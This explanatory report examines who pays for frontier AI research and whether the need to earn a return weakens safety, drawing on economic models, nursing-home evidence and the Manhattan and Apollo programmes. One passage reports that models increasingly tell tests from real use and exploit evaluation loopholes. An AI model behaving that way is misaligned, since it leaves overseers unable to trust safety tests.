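# Who should pay for frontier AI research? State funding, private investment and the pressure to earn a return

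## What does frontier AI research cost, and who pays for it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the research that produces them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the best-known developers, and their models write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developing such models costs more than almost any earlier research programme, and nearly all of the money comes from companies and investors who expect to get back more than they put in (the return requirement). AI safety researchers disagree about whether this requirement pushes developers to cut precautions, and whether states, donors or rich parent companies would be better funders.

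### What the money buys

The largest cost is compute, the computing capacity that trains, tests and runs AI models. Many thousands of specialised chips, working together in a data centre, provide it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that a data centre with one gigawatt of power, enough for roughly a million American homes, costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Servers, the machines that hold the chips, account for 60% of the total cost of owning a data centre, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Electricity is part of the yearly operating costs, so it is a small share of the bill, though a site with enough of it may be hard to find.

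Developers use this compute for both research and development and inference. Research and development includes training runs, in which chips spend weeks or months adjusting a model's internal numbers until it performs well. Inference means running the finished model for users. Every answer takes chip time, so the cost of serving customers rises with the number of customers and the length of their tasks.

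The final training run that produces a released model accounts for a minor part of the cost of research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and that final training runs took only 9.6% of it. The rest went on experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, and models that OpenAI never released. Final runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that had to publish accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. These estimates have wide error bars and measure dollars, not calculations performed, but the pattern held across companies of very different size. If most of the money goes on finding out what works, funders risk a rival learning the answer and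 copying the result for a fraction of the price.

Staff are the other big expense. According to Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending, wages and related costs made up about 15% of MiniMax's expenses in the first nine months of 2025, and research compute made up 45%. For Z.ai, the shares were about 23% and 59% in the first half of that year.

### How fast the cost has grown

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how fast training costs are rising. A 2024 paper, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, put the growth at 2.4 times a year since 2016 for the models that used the most compute. That estimate uses amortised costs, which count only part of the chips' purchase price towards each training run because the chips are used for years on many jobs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth at 3.5 times a year. This roughly matches two other figures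 on the same dashboard. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and chip performance per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year since 2023, which together imply that costs are growing a little over threefold a year.

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates of the record cost of a single training run, which rose from under $1 million a decade ago to hundreds of millions of dollars by July 2026. The record has risen about tenfold since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, roughly doubling each year, which is slower than either of the trends above.

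A training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $8 billion in five years if costs grow 2.4 times a year, and more than $50 billion if they grow 3.5 times a year. A large company could pay $8 billion out of a year's profit, but $50 billion would strain almost anyone. Some of the disagreement between the estimates probably comes from method, since Poleg's chart follows only the record-holder. Some of it comes from secrecy, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models, the amount of training data or the length of training, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. Outsiders have to infer the cost from hardware and performance.

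### From universities to companies

Rising costs changed who does frontier AI research. In 2012, a University of Toronto team built AlexNet, an image-recognition program that set off the current wave of neural network research, using equipment a university could afford. Stanford HAI (2024) argued that the field moved into private companies over the following decade because it needed enormous datasets, custom supercomputers and often billions of dollars, and that academic talent and government support followed.

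The AI Index counted 95 notable models for 2025. Companies produced 87 of them, universities produced one, collaborations between the two produced five, and other organisations produced two. Since 2014, Google has produced 191 notable models, while Stanford and Tsinghua University in Beijing, the two most productive universities, have produced 26 each. Epoch AI, which compiles the underlying list, selects models by hand for technical advances, historical significance or high citation rates. The count therefore omits most academic work, but it leaves little doubt that companies build most of the leading systems.

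The move also changed how much outsiders can check. Developers released 80 of those 95 models without their training code, and only four with fully open training code. Companies have an obvious reason to guard what they sell, but they may also withhold code because they fear misuse. Stanford HAI points out that this secrecy makes it harder for independent researchers to reproduce results or test a developer's safety claims.

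Private firms entered nuclear technology at a later stage than they did AI. According to *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, academics supplied the first ideas, the US government built the weapons, and private firms began building civilian power stations only after a 1954 law. In AI, private firms are leading development while the capabilities and dangers are still emerging.

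### The bill in late 2026

Five technology companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. They record what they pay for it as capital spending, which covers lasting assets such as buildings and chips. For 2026, Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet (Google's parent) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. Together, these four could spend as much as $740 billion. SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, plans to spend up to another $88 billion.

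Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had also committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending by the end of October 2026, according to a Bloomberg tally reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). About $1.3 trillion is for leases that have yet to begin, some of them lasting 30 years, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders. Alphabet accounts for over $1 trillion of the total and Meta for over $800 billion. The total is not comparable to a yearly budget, because it includes both orders due within months and rents due in the 2050s. Each company also reports its commitments differently, and some of the money will be spent on things other than data centres.

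Only part of the $740 billion pays for frontier research. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. About half of Google's compute goes to its cloud business, which rents computers to other firms and runs Google's own models for business customers. Meta uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see on Instagram.

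The spending strains even these companies' finances. In the third quarter of 2026, four of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's account had negative free cash flow, meaning that their capital spending exceeded the cash generated by their operations. Microsoft was the exception. Some of the companies are borrowing to cover the gap. In the same account, the economist Aleksandar Tomic warned that so much borrowing could make credit more expensive for unrelated businesses, and that a slump among the technology giants could spread to the wider economy. If that happened, people with no share in the profits would bear part of the loss.

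### The payers and what they want back

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute because data centres are so expensive to build. OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts of capacity. At $38 billion a gigawatt, building that capacity would have cost about $72 billion, while OpenAI reportedly paid some $16 billion for cloud compute that year. Money therefore usually goes from an investor or customer to the laboratory, then to a cloud company, and then to a chipmaker and a builder.

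Outside investors, such as venture capital funds and pension funds, supply money in exchange for an equity stake. This is ownership of part of the company, usually with a claim on its profits and often with voting rights. Investors gain if the company pays out profits or if they can sell the stake for more than it cost them. Lenders are owed only their money back with interest, however profitable the company becomes.

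Some laboratories have a parent company that pays for them with money from its other businesses, as Alphabet does for Google DeepMind and Meta does for its Superintelligence Labs. Although it has shareholders of its own, a parent company may wait longer than an outside investor for a laboratory to make money, because the models can bring in money indirectly by improving a search engine or drawing customers to a cloud service.

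Customers pay for something they can use now. CNAS divides the market into businesses, consumers and governments, and counts a company's internal use of its own AI, for instance to target advertisements better, as a fourth source of income. Donors want no financial return. They give to support a purpose they care about, and they can stop if they lose faith in it.

States want benefits that can't be paid out to shareholders, such as national security, scientific knowledge or an advantage over other states. They can pursue these through grants and contracts or by running laboratories themselves, but they can also act as investors. China's state-backed investment funds, known as guidance funds, have put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms since 2000, according to Quartz's reporting on the 2026 AI Index. Private investment in AI in the latest year alone was $285.9 billion in the United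 States and $12.4 billion in China.

These roles overlap. Some suppliers of chips or cloud services invest in laboratories, which then spend the money on those suppliers' products. CNAS calls this circular financing. The suppliers profit from the laboratories' spending even if the laboratories never make a profit.

### Revenue, profit and legal form

News reports about AI companies often don't distinguish between revenue, profit and money raised. Revenue is what customers pay. Profit is what remains of revenue after expenses, and if expenses exceed revenue, the difference is a loss. Money raised is what investors or lenders provide in expectation of a return. It keeps a company going, but it is not income.

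In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax had revenue of $53 million and expenses of $314 million, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of its accounts. The revenue covered the $38 million MiniMax spent on compute for serving users, but the remaining $15 million was far less than the $142 million it spent on research compute, even before wages and other expenses. Investors covered the shortfall, hoping that the research would bring in much larger revenue later. By a more speculative estimate, Anthropic also spent more than it earned in 2025, with expenses about twice its revenue.

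An organisation's legal form determines which of these sources it can draw on. A nonprofit can charge for services and run a surplus, but it must use the surplus for its stated purpose and may not distribute it to private owners. This protects the purpose but makes large sums hard to raise, because a nonprofit has no shares to sell, although it can own a company that sells them. An ordinary company can sell shares, and its directors answer to the shareholders who elect them.

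A public benefit corporation, or PBC, falls between the two. It is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. This gives directors legal protection if they turn down profit for the sake of safety. But the requirement doesn't specify how much weight each consideration should get, and shareholders still choose the directors unless the company arranges otherwise.

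### Could private money run out?

In *Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?*, written for the American nonprofit research institution RAND and published in June 2025, Parker, Miller and Levaunt (2025) examine what happens if costs keep rising. They set out a framework of plausible futures for foundation models, which learn from large and varied data and can then serve many purposes. The framework centres on who pays for training, and is meant to help governments and companies judge whether and when a given way of funding is appropriate. It addresses a disagreement over whether governments should fund this work. Some hold that AI could bring world-changing gains in productivity and well-being, with a large advantage for whoever gets there first, and that governments should pool national and global resources to achieve them. Others think private companies may well be able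 to find the money themselves.

So far the evidence favours the second group. Private companies have found sums that would have seemed unrealistic a few years ago. In August 2026, Epoch AI concluded from a study of Anthropic's expansion that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth in frontier compute.

Growth is less certain in the longer run. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute, and that share cannot grow forever. Epoch AI gives an example in which the two companies start with 20% of the total and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. They would hold about 80% within five years. For them to keep quadrupling after that, the whole industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible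 only if AI begins to speed up economic growth dramatically.

A government that took over the whole effort would need about a trillion dollars, roughly what the United States spends on defence in a year. Funding a single laboratory would cost far less. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and part of that goes on serving customers, which a public research programme could largely avoid.

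## Why might the source of the money affect safety?

Whoever pays for frontier AI has some influence over how much of the budget goes on precautions, such as longer testing, tighter security or a delayed release. Economists have theories about why funders who want a return might pay for too few precautions, and how a market might make them pay for enough. Most of these theories are older than modern AI, and none fits it completely.

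### Harm to outsiders

An external cost is harm to people other than those who decide on an activity and profit from it. The damage a factory's smoke does to the neighbours' lungs doesn't add to the factory's bills, so the owner has no financial reason to care about it. Courts can change that by making the owner pay compensation, but they can't collect more than the owner has.

Limited liability lowers this ceiling further. If a company does more damage than it can pay for, its shareholders lose at most the value of their shares, and nobody can take their houses or savings to cover the rest.

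Suppose that an AI disaster would do $10 trillion of damage, and that a developer could make it 0.05 percentage points less likely by spending $1 billion. This precaution would reduce the expected damage by 0.0005 × $10 trillion, or $5 billion, so its benefit to society would be five times its cost. But if the company is worth $1 trillion, its owners can lose at most $1 trillion. The precaution is therefore worth at most 0.0005 × $1 trillion, or $0.5 billion, to them, which is half its cost. A company run purely for its shareholders would not take the precaution, even if the courts were certain to seize everything it owned after a disaster.

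This gap between the company and society appears only when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. If the disaster would cost $500 billion and the courts made the company pay all of it, the same reduction in risk would be worth $250 million to both, so the company would have reason to buy the same precautions that would be worth buying for society.

The example also treats shareholders as if they owned nothing else. A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies would lose money on most of them in a $10 trillion disaster, so it has more reason to want the precaution than the example implies, and more than a founder whose fortune is mostly in the AI company. In practice, nobody can measure a change of 0.05 percentage points in the chance of something that has never happened, so a developer can easily believe whichever estimate would save it money.

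A government that acts for its citizens would count the harm to them, so it would pay for the precaution if at least a fifth of the damage fell on its own country. A laboratory funded by donors probably has fewer assets than a large company, so the threat of a lawsuit restrains it less, and its safety depends heavily on whether its donors and managers care about strangers.

### Cost-cutting that contracts can't prevent

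A government could try to close the gap by writing safety into a contract with a private developer. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, analysed when this works and when the government should provide a service itself. Their main example is prisons. A contract can require a certain number of meals a day, but it can't list every situation in which a guard may use force, so whoever owns the prison decides what the contract leaves open.

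In their model, the prison's manager can put effort e into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). The manager can also put effort i into improving quality, which adds β(i), net of the improvement's running costs. Each unit of effort costs the manager one unit. The government and the manager can both see the quality, but neither could prove it to a court, so they can't make payment depend on it.

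More effort is worthwhile for society until another unit of it adds only one unit of benefit. Economists call this a first-order condition. In the table, a prime marks the gain or loss from one more unit of effort.

| | Effort on cutting costs | Effort on improving quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| Private owner | c′(e) = 1 | ½β′(i) = 1 |
| Public employee | (λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1 | (λ/2)β′(i) = 1 |

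A private owner can cut costs without asking anyone and keeps the whole saving, so the owner ignores the damage the cuts do. To profit from a quality improvement, the owner has to negotiate a higher price with the government, and the two split the gain equally. A private owner therefore puts too much effort into cutting costs and too little into improving quality.

A public employee needs the government's permission for either change, so they negotiate over the net gain, which includes any damage to quality. The employee gets at most half of that gain, and less if the government can take the idea and hire someone else to carry it out. Public employees therefore put too little effort into both tasks. The problem gets worse as λ, the share of the gain that depends on keeping this particular employee, falls from 1 towards 0.

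The difference can be large, as an invented example shows. Suppose savings equal 20 times the square root of effort, and every saving reduces quality by 80% of its value. A private owner makes 100 units of effort, saves 200 and destroys 160 worth of quality, which leaves society 60 worse off after subtracting the effort. A public employee with λ = 1 makes one unit of effort, saves 20 and destroys 16, for a net gain of 3. The largest possible net gain is 4.

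In this model, costs are always lower under private ownership, but quality can be higher or lower. Private ownership is better if cutting costs does little harm to quality, or if there is little to cut and public employees have weak incentives to innovate. Public ownership is better if the harm to quality nearly cancels the savings, and either quality innovation matters little or public employees have almost as much reason to pursue it as private owners do.

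Hart and colleagues concluded that governments should buy weapons from private firms, because innovation matters a great deal and a contract can specify how a weapon must perform. Innovation also matters a great deal in frontier AI, but safety is much harder to specify. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model could therefore pass every test in a developer's contract and still behave badly once people use it.

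They reached the opposite conclusion about armed forces. A private owner of nuclear weapons could demand a huge payment in an emergency, and the government might have to wait for a clear breach of contract before acting. By contrast, it can dismiss a general as soon as it suspects treason. If AI became comparably important to national security, the same argument would count against private ownership.

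The model fits AI badly in other ways. It has one buyer, the government, while AI companies sell to millions of people. Hart and colleagues point out that private supply is ideal when customers can judge quality for themselves and many suppliers compete. Customers can judge whether a chatbot writes good code, but they can't easily judge whether it would help a stranger make a weapon, and they may not care much, since most of the harm would fall on other people. The basic model also assumes an honest government. Officials who take bribes will privatise too much, and officials who hand out jobs to supporters will privatise too little.

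Few AI laboratories work under a contract of this kind, but Hart and colleagues treat regulation as a form of incomplete contract. A similar problem therefore arises if a law requires a private laboratory to be safe but cannot define what that means.

### A test in nursing homes

There are too few frontier laboratories to compare their safety by type of owner, so the evidence has to come from other industries. A useful one is American nursing homes, where many residents can't judge or complain about their care and the government supplies about 75% of the average home's revenue. Some homes belong to private equity funds, which buy companies, often with a lot of borrowed money, and try to sell them later at a profit.

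Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, studied about 12,400 for-profit nursing homes between 2000 and 2017. Private equity funds bought 1,674 of them in 128 deals. The researchers followed 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, and compared changes in the acquired homes with changes in the others. By this comparison, mortality rose by only 0.3 percentage points after a buyout, about 2% of the average rate.

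However, the homes also took in healthier patients after a buyout, which would hide some of the harm. Patients tend to choose a home near where they live, so the researchers compared patients by how much nearer they lived to a private equity home than to another home. This difference in distance strongly predicts which home a patient enters, but is unrelated to how ill the patient appears to be. Using this comparison, the researchers estimated that going to a private equity home raised the chance of dying during the stay or the next 90 days by about 2 percentage points. That is 11% of the average rate, and implies about 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years.

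The homes' staffing and accounts suggest how this happened. After a buyout, interest payments more than tripled, and nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, such as helping patients to move and keeping them clean, worked 3% fewer hours per patient. The homes employed more registered nurses, who do the more medical work, and deaths rose proportionally less among sicker patients than among healthier ones. This looks like the cost-cutting in Hart and colleagues' model, with the cuts concentrated where outsiders would find them hardest to notice.

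The estimate has limits. Private equity funds don't choose homes at random, and the ones they bought were larger and more urban than average. Some patients seem to have suffered no harm or even benefited slightly. An earlier study of five chains in Ohio found little evidence of worse care, but it didn't cover deaths. Another study found that private equity owners increased nursing staff in homes that faced strong competition and reduced it in the others.

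For AI, the most important limit is that every home in the sample was for-profit. The study compares owners under strong, short-term pressure to earn a return with owners under less pressure, and provides no evidence about public ownership. It is therefore more relevant to what kind of investors a laboratory has than to whether it should have any. Most investors in AI laboratories are also counting on growth over many years, so they have less reason to cut budgets for quick savings.

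### Races between developers

Even without external costs, each developer would be under pressure to cut precautions because a rival may get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple model of these race dynamics. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The probability that the winner's AI avoids causing a disaster equals the winner's safety level.

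A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth the safety level times the enmity. Against this, the team makes its own AI more dangerous by ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is a share 1/n of the time if there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance when

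safety level = μ ÷ (enmity × n),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

With μ = 1 and an enmity of 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. Reducing the enmity to 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster to zero with two teams and 60% with five. A higher μ also reduces the risk, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety. With μ still at 1, if two teams with an enmity of 1 learn each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. This is a concern for AI, where developers publish test scores for each new model.

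The teams in this model suffer the full harm of a disaster, unlike the shareholders in the $10 trillion example, and they still cut precautions. They don't need to be motivated by money either. Two governments that each fear the other's success would behave in the same way, and their enmity might well be greater than that between two companies. Suppose that two national projects with an enmity of 1 replace five companies with an enmity of 0.5. By the formula, the chance of disaster falls only from 60% to 50%. If the two governments trusted each other enough to lower their enmity to 0.5, the chance of disaster would fall to zero. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between nations and merging projects.

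The model assumes a single race with one decisive winner, in which only the winner's precautions matter. So far, AI developers have released one system after another, with rivals catching up within months, and a trailing developer's system can also do harm. The model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that an AI needs some safety to be effective in the real world at all. This is a fair objection to the most extreme results, where teams take no precautions, but it is weaker for precautions that customers don't notice, such as guarding against a rare catastrophe.

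### Nonprofits and public research

If having to earn a return causes the trouble, a developer could give up the right to pay out profits. The legal scholar Hansmann made the classic argument for this in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). Someone who pays a charity to feed people in another country can't easily check that the food arrived, a problem Hansmann called contract failure. The owner of a for-profit company could deliver less food and keep the money saved. A nonprofit's managers can't keep it, so they have less to gain from cheating, and donors have some reason to trust them.

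This argument fits safety research well, since a donor to an AI laboratory can't easily tell whether the money made anyone safer. But Hansmann later stressed that contract failure is much weaker for the services that nonprofits typically sell than for those that depend on donations. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* goes further and applies the idea only to donors. On either view, the argument is weaker once a nonprofit laboratory relies on sales to customers. The argument is also about the people who pay, and the victims of an AI disaster might never have paid the laboratory anything.

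Other critics doubt that nonprofit managers are more trustworthy than for-profit ones. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) argues that they can cheat to save themselves effort instead of to make money. According to *Agents Without Principals*, an organisation with no shareholders demanding profits can drift into waste, or into projects its supporters wouldn't have chosen to fund. In AI, the managers may want above all to be first, which is the only motive required in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

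The American economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow set out the argument for public funding of basic research around 1960. Such research has benefits that a company can't capture. A discovery is expensive to make but cheap to share. Society gains most if everyone can use it for free, but then the company that paid for it earns nothing. If the company keeps it secret or patents it, it can earn something, but fewer people benefit. Research is also risky, and a company may refuse a risk that a government could spread over thousands of projects. Companies therefore do less basic research than would be best for society, and public money can make up the difference. The San Francisco Fed, part of the US central banking system, has reviewed similar reasons why market incentives alone are a poor guide for research.

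The Cato Institute (2020), a libertarian think tank, rejects this tradition. It traces the idea that government funding leads to science, then technology, then economic growth to the philosopher Francis Bacon. It argues that the evidence did not support this idea in 1945, when Vannevar Bush used it to call for peacetime federal funding of science.

The Nelson–Arrow argument is a weak case for public funding of frontier models, because private investors already invest heavily in them. It is a better case for public funding of safety research. A company that published a method for detecting when a model is deceiving its users would help every developer and the public, but would capture little of that benefit itself. The argument doesn't cover safety research that also makes a product easier to sell, such as work on getting models to follow instructions reliably.

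### How a market can reward safety

The case for markets starts with this overlap between safety and what customers will pay for. A bank that uses an AI model to answer customers loses money if the model leaks their account details, so it will pay more for a model that doesn't. It can also test several models before buying and switch if the one it chose performs badly. A government official who sets a laboratory's safety budget gets far less information about what goes wrong.

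When harm falls on people other than a developer's customers, liability can make the developer bear the cost by compensating them. Insurance can then put a price on the risk in advance. Because insurers pay the claims, they have a reason to inspect a developer's precautions and charge careless developers more.

Concern for reputation can be an even stronger incentive for safety. Most of a fast-growing company's value comes from profits that investors expect in future, and a scandal can wipe out much of it. If an accident that costs victims $1 billion would reduce the developer's value by $50 billion, the developer has more reason to prevent it than the victims do. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models, and most such risk management is voluntary. Concern for reputation may explain some of these plans,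 although companies may also have hoped to prevent stricter laws.

These mechanisms work best for harms that are common and moderate. Customers learn from accidents that happen often enough to notice, and insurers need a record of past losses to set a premium. No insurer could pay a $10 trillion claim. Even a perfectly run court or insurance market therefore wouldn't make the company in the earlier example pay for the precaution. Damage to its reputation wouldn't either, because that reduces the company's value, and the example already assumes the owners lose all of it.

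Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled the market for everyday safety. One company provides an AI model, and several competing firms build products on it. Tsoy's example is travel agencies that use a chatbot, which might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety, for instance by collecting training data, and then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms can then pay for more safety training of their own before they compete for customers. Accidents cost the firms money, and more safety training makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns.

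The firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the profits of the whole industry. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, so part of what it gains is profit they lose. With five firms and moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), each firm gains about 2.3 times as much from reducing its own accident costs as the industry does. Even so, these five firms invest slightly less than would be best for society, measured as industry profit plus consumers' benefits. With ten firms and equally similar products, they would invest more than that.

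A provider of safety data to AI firms may invest too little, because its work helps every firm but its fees return only part of the benefit. Suppose its flat subscription fees capture half of the benefit, the firms also do their own safety training, and the value of the provider's data to them rises with the square root of the amount. The provider then collects only a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. The firms may make up the shortfall, but each of them pays separately for work the provider could have done once for all of them.

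Making the provider liable doesn't necessarily improve safety. If a regulator moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, Tsoy finds that safety investment stays the same, because the provider passes the cost on through higher fees. Additional liability encourages safety work by making accidents more expensive, but it also discourages that work by making the whole business less profitable. The first effect is larger if safety training can prevent most of the accidents that the provider would have to pay for.

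Tsoy's results depend on firms bearing much of the cost of accidents, and on AI not being so disruptive that one firm can use it to drive the others out of business. In Tsoy's model, more safety training never makes an AI less useful, so it lacks the trade-off that drives Armstrong and colleagues' race. Tsoy also explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. The results give some reason to expect a profit-seeking industry to keep chatbots from insulting customers or misquoting refund policies, but no reason to expect it to pay for the $1 billion precaution.

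## How did states pay for earlier large technology programmes?

A government doesn't have to earn a profit, so it could pay for a precaution that no company would. People who want a state AI project usually cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Apollo, which landed astronauts on the Moon. The United States government was the only funder and customer of both. Neither had a private rival, whereas the Human Genome Project later did.

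### The Manhattan Project

In January 1942, a month after the United States entered the Second World War, President Roosevelt secretly gave tentative approval for an atomic bomb because scientists feared Germany might build one. He gave final approval in December, and the Army ran the project. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, the original estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. By 1946 the project had cost $2.2 billion, about 15 times as much. That is roughly $36 billion in today's money, according to a Reuters figure reported by TechRadar, a technology news site.

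A company with such an overrun and nothing to sell would have had to ask its investors for more money many times, whereas the Army had to persuade very few people. The Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking questions or visiting the sites, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding, though they knew almost nothing about the work.

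Without revenue to guide them, officials judged projects by their military use. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), a wartime agency that paid universities and companies to work on military problems, oversaw the early atomic research. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) reports that OSRD's first condition for any project was that it would help win the war. The agency therefore put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets, which seemed more likely to be useful in a later war. Speed also mattered more than cost. Nobody knew whether enriched uranium or plutonium would be easier to produce, so the Army paid for both, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State. Both worked, and the United States dropped one bomb of each kind on Japan in August 1945.

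Private companies built and ran most of the plants. DuPont ran Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, while Union Carbide and a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran plants at Oak Ridge. Since the government covered their costs, these companies had little to gain from skimping. But the project was not careful about harm to outsiders, and the US government is still cleaning up Hanford's radioactive waste eight decades later.

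The project also continued after its original purpose was gone. By late 1944, Allied intelligence officers had established that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

### Apollo

Congress paid for Apollo openly, in yearly budgets. Apollo began in 1961, after the Soviet Union sent the first human into space and President Kennedy asked for a space programme with "dramatic results in which we could win". The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts the total from 1960 to 1973 at $25.8 billion, or $309 billion in 2025 dollars. The Congressional Research Service gives $19.4 billion, or $98 billion in 2008 dollars. Adjusting that for general inflation since 2008 gives only about $150 billion.

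The Planetary Society gets a higher figure partly because it includes $5.2 billion for buildings, salaries and overheads. It also adjusts for inflation with NASA's own index of aerospace costs, which have risen faster than most prices. The choice of source can therefore roughly double or halve the result of a comparison between AI and Apollo.

Contractors did most of the work here too. NASA's own staff grew from 10,200 in 1960 to 34,300 in 1965, while its contractors' workforce grew from 30,500 to 376,700 (Kantor and Whalley, *Moonshot*, 2023). Private firms employed about 90% of the people working for NASA in 1965, and universities only 1.7%. NASA's first head, T. Keith Glennan, disliked expanding the government payroll and hoped that contracts would strengthen the aerospace industry. Most of the people who built Apollo therefore worked for companies that had to earn a return, even though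 the programme itself did not.

The Congressional Research Service thinks both programmes had a hard-to-copy advantage because each had one clear goal and the government would use the result itself. It contrasts them with the energy research that Congress funded after the 1973 oil crisis. That research was supposed to produce varied, clean and commercially viable energy, and these aims sometimes conflicted. One of its best-known ventures, the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, closed in 1986 after energy prices fell and the Reagan administration withdrew support. A state AI project would probably be more like the energy programme. A government could set it a target, but no single achievement would show that the work was finished, and much of the value would depend on businesses and the public using the models.

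### How AI spending compares

The table compares the two programmes with AI and earlier private investment booms. The estimate for AI in 2026 is from the research firm TS Lombard, as reported in *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* (Roeloffs, 2026). The figures for cloud companies, telecoms and housing are from *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026).

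| Spending | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% |
| Apollo, peak year | 0.4% |
| All of NASA, mid-1960s | over 0.7% |
| Telecoms and fibre networks, 2000 | 1.2% |
| Largest cloud companies' capital spending, 2025 | 1.4% |
| AI and data centres in the US, 2026 | about 2% |
| Largest cloud companies' capital spending, 2027–2029 (forecast) | about 3% a year |
| Housing, 2005 | 6.6% |

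Relative to the economy, AI spending in 2026 is about five times as large as either state programme at its peak. Dreier calculates in *A new accounting for Apollo* that the whole of Apollo would have cost $641 billion if it had taken the same share of the 2019 economy. The American economy has grown by about half since 2019 in dollar terms, so the equivalent today would be a little under $1 trillion, spread over 13 years. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta could spend three quarters of that in 2026.

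But the figures for Apollo and the Manhattan Project cover one project each, including wages, while the AI figures cover the data centres of a whole industry. Only part of that capacity is used for frontier research. OpenAI's $50 billion compute commitment for 2026 is about 0.16% of US GDP, less than half of Apollo's share in its peak year.

It is also hard to say how much of the investment is due to AI. Companies would have bought some of these computers anyway, and they build some of their data centres abroad. Epoch AI therefore counts only investment inside the United States, adding together data-centre construction, networking equipment, and business spending on computers above the 2015 to 2022 trend. This total can still include ordinary office computers, because the official statistics don't separate them from AI servers.

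Shares of GDP also don't show how much a programme strains the government's budget. In their peak years, the Manhattan Project took 1% of federal spending and Apollo 2.2%. The federal government now spends roughly 23% of GDP, so taking over all of this year's AI investment would take almost 9% of its budget. Private companies can at least rent out the data centres they build, whereas there were no other buyers for Moon rockets.

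### How state funding ends

Apollo's spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing, because developing the rockets and spacecraft cost more than flying them. Once Apollo 11 had beaten the Soviet Union to the Moon, politicians had less reason to keep paying. In 1970 NASA cancelled the last three planned missions, Apollo 18, 19 and 20, although it had already bought much of the hardware. The last crew left the Moon in December 1972, and NASA then told Congress that the programme had met its objectives and needed no money for 1974.

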